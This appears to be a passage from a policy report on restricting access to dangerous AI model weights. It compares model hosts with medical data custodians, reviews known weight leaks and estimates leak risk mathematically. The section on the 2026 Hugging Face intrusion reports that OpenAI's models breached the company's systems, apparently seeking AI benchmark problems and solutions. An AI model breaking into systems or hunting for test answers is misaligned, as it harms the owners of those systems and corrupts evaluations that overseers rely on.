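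| dbGaP | A committee of NIH staff | Apply with their institution's signature and accept the terms of use | At their institution or in the cloud |
| UK Biobank | Its access team and an access committee | Register, take training and work under a contract their institution has signed | At their institution until 2024, now almost always on UK Biobank's platform |
| US research data centers | The Census Bureau and the agencies that own the data | Pass a background check and swear an oath of confidentiality | In a secure centre or over a controlled connection |
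| ONS secure service | An accreditation panel | Pass a course and get the project approved | On ONS systems |

The penalties differ more than the forms do. Someone who breaks the Census Bureau's oath can go to prison for up to five years, while a researcher who breaks the terms of a medical database usually loses access and perhaps a job. A model host is more like the medical databases, because it can write contracts but can't make it a crime to break them.

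UK Biobank is the most useful comparison because it is large and has published a detailed account of its own failures. Its June 2026 Oversight Committee report describes its checks (UK Biobank, 2026). An institution needs a track record of health research, staff look into each researcher's background, and ethicists review applications. Institutions must accept a non-negotiable contract and report every year, and staff compare published papers with the approved project. These requirements go considerably beyond what Google DeepMind asks of people who want the AlphaFold 3 weights.

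According to the report, UK Biobank had to notify 28,582 researchers when it suspended access in April 2026. Its support team normally handles about 750 queries a week, around a third of which concern applications and registration.

### The Five Safes

Custodians of many of these systems describe their controls with the Five Safes, a framework that began at the UK's Office for National Statistics in 2003 with four parts. They assess the project, people, setting, data and outputs separately. They can offset weakness in one area with strength in another, for example by giving less trusted people less detailed data.

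| Safe | Question | UK Biobank's answer before 2024 | The nearest equivalent for downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this an appropriate use? | Approved health research in the public interest | A review of purpose |
| People | Will the users follow the rules? | Vetted researchers | Vetted holders |
| Settings | Does the place of work prevent misuse? | A contract with security requirements | The same |
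| Data | How much harm could the file do? | Records without names or other identifiers | None, unless the host weakens the model |
| Outputs | Are the results safe to release? | A review of publications | None, since the holder can run the model in private |

UK Biobank had an answer to all five questions, but it relied on a promise for settings, and it checked outputs only after the researcher had the data. In March 2026, medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical privacy, complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank seemed not to check outputs and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes. UK Biobank's own report confirmed the first point three months later.

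The Five Safes framework is still in use despite the embarrassment. In July 2026 the British government's Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), guidance on how approved users should get such data. The guidance centres on the Five Safes, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026).

A host could apply the same five questions to a plan for restricted weights. The example model's vetted-researcher tier, with its 300 approved holders, covers projects and people well but relies on a contract alone for the other three. UK Biobank operated in roughly this way for 12 years.

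### Careless uploads and missing deletions

From 2012 to 2024, UK Biobank sent files to researchers on more than 4,000 projects. It removed names, addresses and other identifiers beforehand, and institutions promised to keep the files secure and to delete them when a project ended, normally after three years.

Most of the exposures UK Biobank knows about were accidents. Scientific journals often require researchers to publish the code behind an analysis, and some researchers uploaded their data to GitHub along with the code. Rocher and Morley's *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* cites a Guardian investigation that found UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 people.

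UK Biobank replied that the files held no identifying information and that nobody had identified a participant against their will. But the Guardian identified one cooperating participant from two easily known facts. This shows that identification is possible, but not how often attempts would succeed.

Eighty notices for 4,000 projects is about one for every 50. The true rate of exposure could be higher, because the figure counts only the exposures UK Biobank found, or lower, because one project can attract several notices. The people responsible were vetted scientists who did not mean to leak anything. Someone who fine-tunes the example model could make the same mistake by saving the result to a model hub with the wrong privacy setting.

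Deletion went worse, with about 700 institutions whose contracts had expired failing to confirm, despite reminders, that they had deleted their data. About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data, so if the 700 are among them, 47% didn't confirm deletion. At the same rate, about 140 of the example model's 300 holders would fail to return a signed statement of deletion after six months. Most would probably have forgotten or moved on, but the host couldn't distinguish them from holders who had kept the weights on purpose.

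### From downloads to remote rooms

A remote room is a computer system where approved people work on files they can't take away. Statistical agencies have long kept their most confidential records in such rooms. UK Biobank adopted one partly because the full genomes of half a million people take up petabytes, far more than most universities could download. It opened this room, the Research Analysis Platform, to all approved researchers in 2021 and never allowed downloads of the genomes. Researchers could still download smaller files, such as medical histories and questionnaires.

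In mid-2024 UK Biobank stopped nearly all new downloads. Researchers on about 3,000 existing projects kept their copies, and around 1,200 of those projects were still running in April 2026. UK Biobank had also exempted about 200 institutions from the ban, some because its platform lacked tools for analysing medical images. A custodian that stops handing out copies therefore still has to wait years for the old ones to expire.

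Researchers needed to export their results from the platform to publish them, but UK Biobank had no system for checking that the exported files contained only results. It relied on training and on a rule against disguising participants' records as analysis.

### The records offered for sale in 2026

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records, including one that advertised data on all 500,000 participants.

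UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered the data so that it could be exported from the platform. The lead researchers at two of the hospitals involved say the sellers were a postgraduate student and a temporary employee who weren't registered users and had each used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank has had little chance to verify these explanations, which come from institutions with an interest in blaming a junior outsider.

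If they are true, stricter vetting of applicants would have made no difference in those two cases. The hospitals were real, the projects had approval, and the registered colleagues were who they claimed to be. Organizations that host restricted weights should expect the same problem, since approved researchers share offices with people nobody has reviewed. UK Biobank's platform has added multi-factor authentication, but someone who lends a colleague a password may also share the login code.

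UK Biobank could easily trace the data because it gives participants different code numbers in each project, so its analysts could match a seller's screenshot to the project that had received those numbers. But a match to a project doesn't establish who took the data. In the remaining case, the screenshot matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but a dataset that the hospital's lead researcher obtained from the seller matched a project at a hospital in Shanghai. In June, UK Biobank still couldn't explain the discrepancy, but it had banned Chao-Yang and a partner hospital and said it might reconsider once the investigation ended.

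UK Biobank says it believes nobody bought the data, but this is hard to be sure of because the Chao-Yang researcher and a UK Biobank contractor both got datasets from sellers. UK Biobank's monitoring had missed all the listings, and the independent expert who reviewed the case thought UK Biobank might never have learned of them without the tip.

Alibaba removed the three listings, and UK Biobank banned the institutions it had linked to them. On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank also shut the platform to everybody. This cut off analyses still running and kept thousands of honest researchers from the data for at least six months. Researchers wrote in about thesis deadlines and funded projects. UK Biobank first told them to expect access again in early May, but its chief executive later moved this to September in a message, *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026). According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源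 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), UK Biobank had passed an outside security check as of 22 October but was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control health records. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), an invitation to local users, describes a staged reopening.

Closing the platform at least protected the data still on it. A model host has no such remedy once copies are out.

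UK Biobank will now check everything that leaves its platform. Doing this by hand at its usual scale would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system, due in 2027. Until then, Collins has promised that researchers will at first be unable to download results, and that downloads will later go through a manual check with limited capacity. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds that it will restrict uploads from untrusted sources. Only institutions that are up to date with training, annual reports and deletions will regain access, which gives the 700 a stronger reason to reply than a reminder did.

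An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientists' comments, called the end of participant-level downloads the most important change, because the old arrangement had a weakness "built on trust". Rocher and Morley also favour secure research environments, but with other layers of protection around them. The sale supports both views, but it happened on a platform that was supposed to have ended downloads. A secure research environment protects data only if someone checks what users export from it.

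### Models trained on restricted data

A researcher can also take data out of a secure system by training a model on it. Generative models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and someone who has the weights may be able to prompt the model to reproduce that data. UK Biobank considers this a realistic possibility for its own records and wants a fast review of the risk.

NIH acted on the same worry in its notice of 28 March 2025, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025). The notice bars approved users of NIH's controlled human genomic data from entering the data into public AI tools and from sharing generative models trained on it, or those models' parameters. The National Cancer Institute, which is part of NIH, says approved users may still develop such models but must either renew the project to keep using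 them or delete them when it closes.

In a later request for comments, NIH called the ban on sharing a temporary pause and acknowledged that techniques exist for reducing leakage. That December, NIH proposed revising its policy on sharing genomic data and setting common rules for deciding which data need controlled access.

The notice treats weights as a possible copy of the data. This is a sensible precaution, but a model could memorise very little, and then the pause blocks useful work without improving privacy. The notice also creates a duty for hubs that capability tests would miss. A weak model that predicts disease from DNA might be L1 in every dangerous domain on DeepSeek's scale and still be unfit for public download. A host should therefore ask where the training data came from before it assigns a tier.

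### Biosecurity Data Levels

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) borrow from these systems to address a different danger, that a model could learn from data about viruses how to design worse ones. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for newly created data, with controls that build up from one level to the next.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main controls |
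|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, activity logs, limits on download speed |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species or escape detection | Verified identity, hardware keys, watermarks |
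| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use, work inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, a secure environment with closer tracking |

The evidence that controlling data limits capability is early but encouraging. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data and found that it did worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, was poor at predicting the fitness of human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors later fine-tuned Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses, it got better at predicting unseen viral sequences and which Covid variants would escape immunity.

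That last experiment confirms that the data matter, but it also shows that anyone with the weights and the data can restore the missing ability. Bloomfield and colleagues draw the hopeful conclusion that developers can publish weights with less worry if access to the data stays restricted. The plan works only if functional data, such as measurements of how mutations affect transmission, are hard to do without. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the levels would need revision if this works more generally.

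The plan wouldn't help with the example model, because a model learns to attack software mostly from software itself, and nobody can restrict access to the world's public code.

At the higher levels, users would run their code in a secure environment that holds the data, and a reviewer would check anything they export for dangerous sequences and instructions as well as private information. The system should block researchers from exporting the raw weights of any model they train there on high-hazard data. *BioTIER* similarly recommends that chatbots restrict some content about the most dangerous pathogens, even for verified researchers.

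The governance half of *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* also criticizes the existing committees. NIH's committees can take months to decide on a request for genetic data, some scientists have found their decisions arbitrary or aimed at unpopular research, and appealing is difficult or impossible. The paper calls for an independent Pathogen Data Board to write objective rules, with guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. The rules would bind private companies as well as government grantees, and the restrictions would lift for pathogens causing a serious outbreak. Copying NIH would therefore not give AI developers a good appeals process.

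### How far the comparison holds

A data custodian can release less detailed data. UK Biobank reports where participants live to the nearest square kilometre, or ten kilometres in thinly populated areas, and blurs faces in brain scans. It also tells researchers to suppress very small numbers in published tables. Most medical studies can still be done with these limits, because a researcher studying whether smoking causes a disease, for example, doesn't need participants' addresses.

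A custodian can also limit the damage from a leak by giving each project only part of the data. If UK Biobank gave each of 300 projects data on a random tenth of its participants, a leak from one project would expose 50,000 people rather than all 500,000. But a tenth of the example model's weights would be useless, so each holder needs all of them, and a leak from any one holder releases the whole capability.

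Weakening the model doesn't solve this problem, because the people who most need access are studying what the stronger model can do. If the host cut the example model's cyber score from 72 to below 60, the score of the best open-weight model, the model would drop to L1 and wouldn't need a gate, but it would also lose the capabilities they want to study. A weakened copy might be enough for someone who wants to learn how fine-tuning removes refusals, so a host could offer that first.

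The outputs of data analysis and AI models are harder to compare. A table of average blood pressure reveals almost nothing about one patient, so a reviewer can approve its release after a quick look. The example model's ordinary output might be a working attack on a hospital's network, in a file no bigger than the table. The weights, however, are far larger than a results file, so a remote room could block their export by limiting file size. The records stolen from UK Biobank were tables small enough to pass as results, and UK Biobank has reported no theft of the genomes.

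Leaked weights are also immediately useful to a criminal, while a thief who wants to harm a particular UK Biobank participant first has to work out which record belongs to that person. UK Biobank could describe its incident as contained partly for that reason, but a host could not say the same of a model that had appeared on a marketplace for a week.

UK Biobank has to protect its records for decades, because a person's genome stays sensitive for life and reveals something about their children. The example model's host needs its restriction to hold for only about six months, so it can tolerate holders forgetting their contracts and never deleting their copies, provided that these failures come late. UK Biobank's figures don't show whether they would, because they include the number of exposures and missing deletions but not how long after the download each one happened.

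## Whether gated weights have stayed contained

Leaks of AI models are easier to date than UK Biobank's exposures, because the leakers have usually posted the files publicly. Only a few leaks are confirmed. The best documented is that of LLaMA, which Meta offered to researchers who applied for access, much as the host of the example model would.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that LLaMA matched or beat much larger models such as GPT-3 in benchmark tests. Meta gave the full weights to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use.

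On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The weights spread by torrent, where people downloading a file also pass pieces of it to each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Someone also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page for the model. According to Analytics India Magazine, the proposal appeared alongside Meta's application form, apparently as a joke about having to apply.

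The leaked copy probably came from an approved holder. Analytics India Magazine reports that the files still contained a unique identifier that Meta had added to trace leakers, though a colleague of the account's owner or a thief could have posted them. The identifier didn't deter or slow the leak. Meta doesn't seem to have publicly named anyone, and the torrent was still up days later.

Meta acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the process as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole, who directed the AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta was now in the worst position of all, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". He was right about the effect of the approval process from then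 on, since the people most likely to keep filling in the form were those who wanted to obey the licence.

The leak didn't make Meta more restrictive. The company said it would continue its open research, according to Guzman's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023). That June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to complain that the vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. A week later, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* relayed a report that the company wanted to let businesses use the next version. Meta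 released Llama 2 in July as a free download. It had favoured open release before the leak, so the leak may have had little to do with that decision.

LLaMA is better evidence of how fast weights can spread than of how much harm follows. The senators' letter warns of potential misuse for spam, fraud, malware and harassment (U.S. Senate, 2023). CyberScoop thought that people could easily use the model to write spam or disinformation, but that fine-tuning it for worse purposes would take a fair amount of skill.

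If the example model leaked as quickly as LLaMA, its restriction would last 7 of the roughly 180 days the host needs, or 4%. The host would vet users much more strictly than Meta did, which might delay a leak, but the LLaMA case can't show by how much.

### Leaks from a partner and from a developer

Developers sometimes give weights to business partners before anyone else, and those copies can leak too. In January 2024, a model called Miqu, from the French AI company Mistral, appeared on 4chan. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

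The copy was watermarked. It was also quantised, meaning that Mistral had stored its weights less precisely to make the file smaller. Mensch called it an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, so those customers can't have had the model for much more than six months before it leaked.

Old partner copies can still be valuable. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in most early tests, the leaked model, Miqu, did at least as well as Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published. Anyone hosting restricted weights should therefore hold partners to the same contracts and deletion dates as everyone else. Mistral had given copies to only a few customers, which it chose itself, and one still leaked.

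Keeping the weights on the developer's own servers removes the risk from outside holders, but someone can still steal them from the developer. Anlatan, the company behind the writing and image service NovelAI, added image generation on 3 October 2022. Customers used the model through a website and never received a copy. By the end of November, copies were circulating, and the company was sending GitHub takedown notices for links to them.

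One of those notices, from Anlatan (2022), illustrates how hard the cleanup was. It lists a repository with direct links to the stolen software and 23 copies of that repository made by other users. Anlatan complained that it had caught the same user once before. GitHub could remove all 24 repositories without affecting the files they linked to.

A fourth case is less certain. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, which rests on a single report, the image generator Stable Diffusion reached 4chan before its planned public release in August 2022, and people there used it to make pornographic fakes of celebrities. The entry doesn't establish who leaked the file. Stability AI was about to publish the model anyway, so the leak shortened the planned restriction only a little. A leak in the last week of the example model's six months would also shorten its restriction only a little.

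### Unauthorised use of hosted models

There seem to have been no confirmed public leaks of restricted weights in 2025 or 2026. That may be partly because few developers tried anything between publishing their weights and keeping them on their own servers. The incidents that made the news involved people gaining unauthorized access to hosted models.

In 2025, an employee of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, accidentally left an access key in a GitHub repository. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that the key gave access to several unreleased Grok models. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had offered to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed the model's online location and got in through one of Anthropic's vendors.

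Despite the headline, neither incident was a leak of weights, so the developers could still cut off the intruders. The intruders would keep any answers they had already received, which could do damage if those answers included working attacks.

### What the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face reached

A breach of the hub could do more harm than a careless holder, because the hub stores every publisher's gated models. The closest known case is an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, public datasets or Spaces, the apps that people run on the hub.

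According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later found that the intruders had also reached five customers' datasets, an internal database, a small number of code repositories, and a stored secret containing 136 keys. The company found no sign that they had copied the database in bulk, or that any unauthorised change had reached the software it distributes. OpenAI, whose models were responsible, did not at first say what data the models had accessed, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

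None of these accounts states whether the intruders read any gated weights. The finding about tampering doesn't settle it, because it covers public models and someone can copy a file without altering it. Even an assurance that nobody had read the files would only mildly comfort a publisher with restricted weights on the hub, because the incident is a poor test of what a thief who wanted weights could get. The five datasets appeared to be connected with AI benchmark problems and solutions, which OpenAI thinks its models were looking for.

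The stolen credentials deserve as much attention as the datasets, because a thief with a token from one of the example model's 300 holders could download the weights as usual, and any download record would point to the innocent holder. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It had also revoked tokens after an earlier breach, when it suspected that someone had seen secrets stored in Spaces, as TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports. No public evidence shows that anyone obtained gated weights this way in either breach. A host could reduce the risk by cancelling every holder's token after a breach and requiring a new login for each download.

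### Restricted releases with no known leak

Some restricted weights seem not to have leaked. OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, and nobody is known to have leaked it before its release. There are also no widely reported leaks of OPT-175B, which Meta has offered on application since May 2022, or of the AlphaFold 3 weights, which Google DeepMind has given to non-commercial users since late 2024.

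GPT-2 is the easiest case to explain, because OpenAI shared the largest version with few others. That makes it closer to a hosted model than to one where 300 parties hold the weights.

OPT-175B is a more interesting case because comparing it with LLaMA makes a rough natural experiment. Meta took applications for both, nine months apart, and only LLaMA is known to have leaked. Tighter control of OPT-175B is unlikely to explain this, since Meta could presumably vet applicants just as well nine months later. But demand for the two models was very different. At the common two bytes per parameter, OPT-175B takes up 350 gigabytes, while the smallest LLaMA takes up 14 and fits on a good gaming PC. Hobbyists who got hold of OPT-175B couldn't have run it at home. From the summer of 2022, anyone with the hardware to run it could also use BLOOM, an open model of about the same size.

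With AlphaFold 3, it is harder to separate the effect of access controls from the effect of low demand for leaked weights. Most of the people who want the model are academic scientists, who can get the weights by filling in a form or use Google's server. The main group left out is companies, and a drug company's lawyers would object to building a product on pirated weights. The identifier in each copy might worry a scientist with a career to protect, but similar marks didn't prevent the LLaMA or Miqu leaks.

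Copies may also have leaked without anybody noticing. Every leak described above became known because someone posted the files, or links to them, where strangers could see them. A drug company that borrowed a copy of AlphaFold 3 from a university would keep quiet about it, and so would an intelligence agency that stole a model for its own use. Miqu was public for days, and people still argued about what it was until Mensch told them. UK Biobank missed the marketplace listings until it got a tip.

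Being unable to detect leaks matters more for the example model than for AlphaFold 3, because a criminal group with a strong hacking model has good reason to keep it private. If no copy appears online for six months, the host still can't rule out that someone is using a leaked copy privately.

### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the incidents at xAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, since none is known to have exposed restricted weights. It also excludes the ungated copies that Meta's later licences allow.

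| Release | Outside holders | Time to leak | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version (2019) | Few | No known leak before publication, nine months later | None known |
| OPT-175B (2022) | Not known | No known leak in over four years | None known |
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Not known | Not known, but reportedly before the public release | Not established |
| NovelAI's image model (2022) | None intended | Less than two months after launch | Theft from the developer |
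| LLaMA (2023) | Not known | 7 days | Probably an authorised holder |
| Miqu (2024) | A few customers | Little more than six months at most | A partner's employee |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Not known | No known leak in about two years | None known |

The table's four leaks in seven releases don't give a meaningful leak rate. Leaks get more news coverage than uneventful restrictions, so the table probably includes a much larger share of the failures than of the successes. Calculating a rate for thefts such as NovelAI's would require counting every developer that has ever kept weights on a server, which nobody has done.

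Counting only models that developers gave to outside applicants is fairer but no more precise. There are three such models, OPT-175B, LLaMA and AlphaFold 3, and one is known to have leaked. Even if they were a random sample, which they aren't, a 95% confidence interval for the true leak rate would run from 1% to 91%. If Stable Diffusion also leaked from an approved applicant, the count becomes two out of four and the interval 7% to 93%. Either result is consistent with almost every gated model leaking or almost none.

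The leak times are biased as well. Late leaks may be missing, because people are less likely to leak an outdated model and journalists are less likely to write about it. Every leak with any known timing came within roughly six months, which looks bad for a restriction that has to last that long, but the missing late leaks could make leaks seem faster than they are. The number of holders is unknown in most rows, so we can't tell from the table whether releases with more holders leak sooner.

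None of the seven cases tests a strict gate either. The senators thought Meta had hardly vetted anyone for LLaMA, and Google's check for AlphaFold 3 is light. Nobody seems to have published results from giving a widely wanted model to a few hundred carefully vetted outsiders, so the example model's host would be the first to try it.

In these cases, weights have leaked from a partner, from a developer's own systems and, very probably, from an approved researcher, so a host that secures only one of these still risks leaks from the other two. Marking each copy may help to trace a leak, but it hasn't reliably prevented leaks. No developer in the table is known to have recovered its weights.

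For planning, LLaMA is the best match of the seven for the example model, because many people wanted it and could run it. It's still an optimistic match in one respect, because the people who spread LLaMA seem to have been mostly enthusiasts who wanted a free chatbot. A model that can break into computer systems would also attract criminals and governments, who can pay for a copy.

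## How the chance of a leak grows with the number of holders

Too few leaks are known to estimate how likely the next one is, but a host can work out how the likelihood changes with the number of copies it hands out. The result depends heavily on how often approved holders leak the weights, which nobody has measured.

### The basic formula

Suppose each holder leaks at a rate of r per year. A rate of 0.1% means that about one holder in 1,000 leaks each year. Over a very short time dt, a holder avoids leaking with probability 1 − r·dt, and multiplying these probabilities over t years gives exp(−rt). If n holders leak independently, the chance that none leaks is [exp(−rt)]ⁿ = exp(−rnt), so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − exp(−rnt).

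| Yearly leak rate per holder | 30 holders, six months | 300 holders, six months | 300 holders, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.15% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 14% | 26% |
| 1% | 14% | 78% | 95% |

The risk of a leak depends only on the number of holders multiplied by how long they hold the weights, so 300 holders for six months carry the same risk as 150 holders for a year (150 holder-years in both cases). Doubling the number of holders roughly doubles the risk while it is small, but extra holders add little once it is large, because somebody has probably leaked the weights already.

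In these figures, each holder is one person. If each of the 300 holders is instead a laboratory of 20 people, an annual leak rate of 0.01% per person raises the chance of a leak within a year from 3% to 45%. The count should include system administrators and anyone who handles the backups, who probably aren't named on the application.

### Unequal and connected holders

Holders leak at different rates, and the total risk depends on the sum of those rates, so one careless holder can add more risk than hundreds of careful ones. Suppose 299 of the holders each leak at a rate of 0.01% a year and the last one, who keeps the weights on a shared laptop, leaks at a rate of 50% a year. The chance of a leak within a year is 41%. Halving the leak rates of the 299 careful holders would lower it only to 40%, while removing the careless one would lower it to 3%. An inspection of a few typical holders would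 probably miss the careless one.

The chance of a leak also grows with the number of holders when people leak on principle. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which anyone can take an action alone and everyone wants what is best for the world. Each person estimates the action's value with random error and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person decides for everybody. If the action's harm equals one standard deviation of that error, the chance that somebody acts is already about 50% with four people.

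With 300 holders, the harm from publishing the weights would have to be about 3.6 times the typical error to keep that chance below 5%. This exaggerates the danger, because contracts and career concerns will stop many people from acting on such a judgement, but a host still can't rely on good intentions. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their reasoning, or at least take into account that others have considered the same question and held back. A host could give holders a formal way to argue that the weights should be public, which might satisfy some who would otherwise publish them alone.

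Holders at the same university share some risk, because they may keep their copies on the same computing cluster, where one stolen administrator password would expose them all. We can model this by adding a yearly break-in rate for each institution, s, to the individual rate for each holder, r. With n holders at m institutions, the total yearly rate is nr + ms. If r is 0.1% and s is 0.5%, then 300 holders at 300 institutions have an 83% chance of a leak within a year, while 300 holders at 30 institutions have a 36% chance. Concentrating holders in fewer places reduces the risk, provided that the shared systems are no easier to break into, but it also favours large institutions that can support many holders.

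Some of the risk doesn't depend on the holders. If thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer or the hub, that 5% remains even if the developer approves no holders.

### Estimating the rate from leaks that haven't happened

If the example model's six months pass and no copy appears, the host has 150 holder-years of experience without a leak. That record can't rule out a leak rate as high as about 2% per holder per year. This figure is a 95% upper bound, found by setting the chance of seeing no leak, exp(−150r), equal to 5%, which gives r = ln(20)/150. Dividing three by the number of holder-years gives nearly the same answer.

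A rate of 2% would be unsafe, because the same 300 holders would then have a 95% chance of a leak in another six months. The record is consistent with both a scheme that is almost certain to fail and one that would last for decades.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a new treatment on a few patients. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact upper bound on the rate of harm when none of n patients is harmed as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 5% for a 95% bound. They warn against concluding from a small study that a treatment is harmless. In their example, the cancer drug cisplatin causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. Seven patients without hearing loss are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that an added treatment brings the rate below 31%, but ruling out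 a rare harm takes far more patients.

To show that a holder's chance of leaking is below 0.1% a year, the host would need about 3,000 holder-years without a leak, which is ten years with 300 holders. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take the same number of holders a century. Several hosts could pool their records, but they would have to assume that people are equally tempted by all of their models.

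The calculation also assumes that the host would notice every leak. When a study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If the host would notice only half of all leaks, its upper bound doubles to 4% a year. The host may notice fewer than half of the leaks of a hacking model, because criminals would keep it to themselves.

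UK Biobank vets its researchers and has a record of about one takedown notice for every 50 projects, which gives a rough leak rate. If each project lasts three years, that is one notice for every 150 project-years, or 0.7% a year. At that rate, the example model would have a 63% chance of leaking within six months. The comparison is loose, partly because a small table is easier to upload by accident than a huge file of weights.

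Until better data exist, a host should plan for a range of rates instead of picking one. If 0.01% and 1% seem equally likely, the chance of a leak within a year is the average of 3% and 95%, or 49%. Averaging the two rates before applying the formula would give 78%, which is too high.

### Grimes's model of shared secrets

The best-known attempt to measure how well large groups keep secrets is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which was meant to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would have come out by now. It assumes that everyone involved has the same small chance each year of exposing the secret, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough.

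Grimes estimated that chance from three real scandals. For each, he took the number of people who might have known and the number of years before the secret came out, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then. The last column of the table applies his rates to the 6,000 people who might have access to the example model.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year | Chance of a leak among 6,000 people in a year |
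|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 | 2.4% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 | 2.5% |
| Faulty forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 | 77% |

Grimes used the lowest rate, about four in a million, to favor the conspirators. Even so, he found that a group could keep the chance of exposure under 5% for five years only if it had at most about 2,500 members, or for ten years if it had at most about 1,250.

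In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) soon pointed out that Grimes had used a formula for a constant number of conspirators when the number was changing. As a result, the calculated chance that a secret had already come out could fall over time, even though a leak can't be undone. Grimes published a *Correction* (2016), which did not change his results for groups of constant size. Another reader objected in the same thread that three cases are too few to support a general rate, especially when the rate for one is more than 50 times higher than for the others. The paper's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

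Grimes set the group's yearly leak rate at 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each person's chance of leaking in a year and N is the size of the group, so the rate can never exceed one leak a year, however many people know the secret. In the 2016 paper, a secret shared by 714,000 drug-company employees takes 3.17 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, kept essentially the same leak rate but counted in weeks, and a secret shared by 886,640 such employees reached a 95% chance in 45 weeks. Most of the difference comes from the change of unit. The formula 1 − exp(−rnt) gives about a year for the first group and 44 weeks for the second, whichever unit is used. For a few hundred holders with low leak rates, the two formulas give nearly the same results.

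The fullest criticism is Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), a philosopher's reply to the idea that somebody always talks. Hagen's main objection is that all three secrets Grimes used came out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so the sample may make leaks look too common. Hagen also thinks the group sizes could be wrong by orders of magnitude, because Grimes counted whole organisations when few of their staff would have known. That error would make leaks look too rare. If only 300 of the agency's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, the rate would be 100 times higher, at about 0.04% a year.

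Hagen adds that people often ignore leaks. Insiders had described the NSA's surveillance years before Edward Snowden, with little effect, because they lacked his documents. This objection doesn't help a host, because anyone who downloads leaked weights can run them, even if most people ignore the leak.

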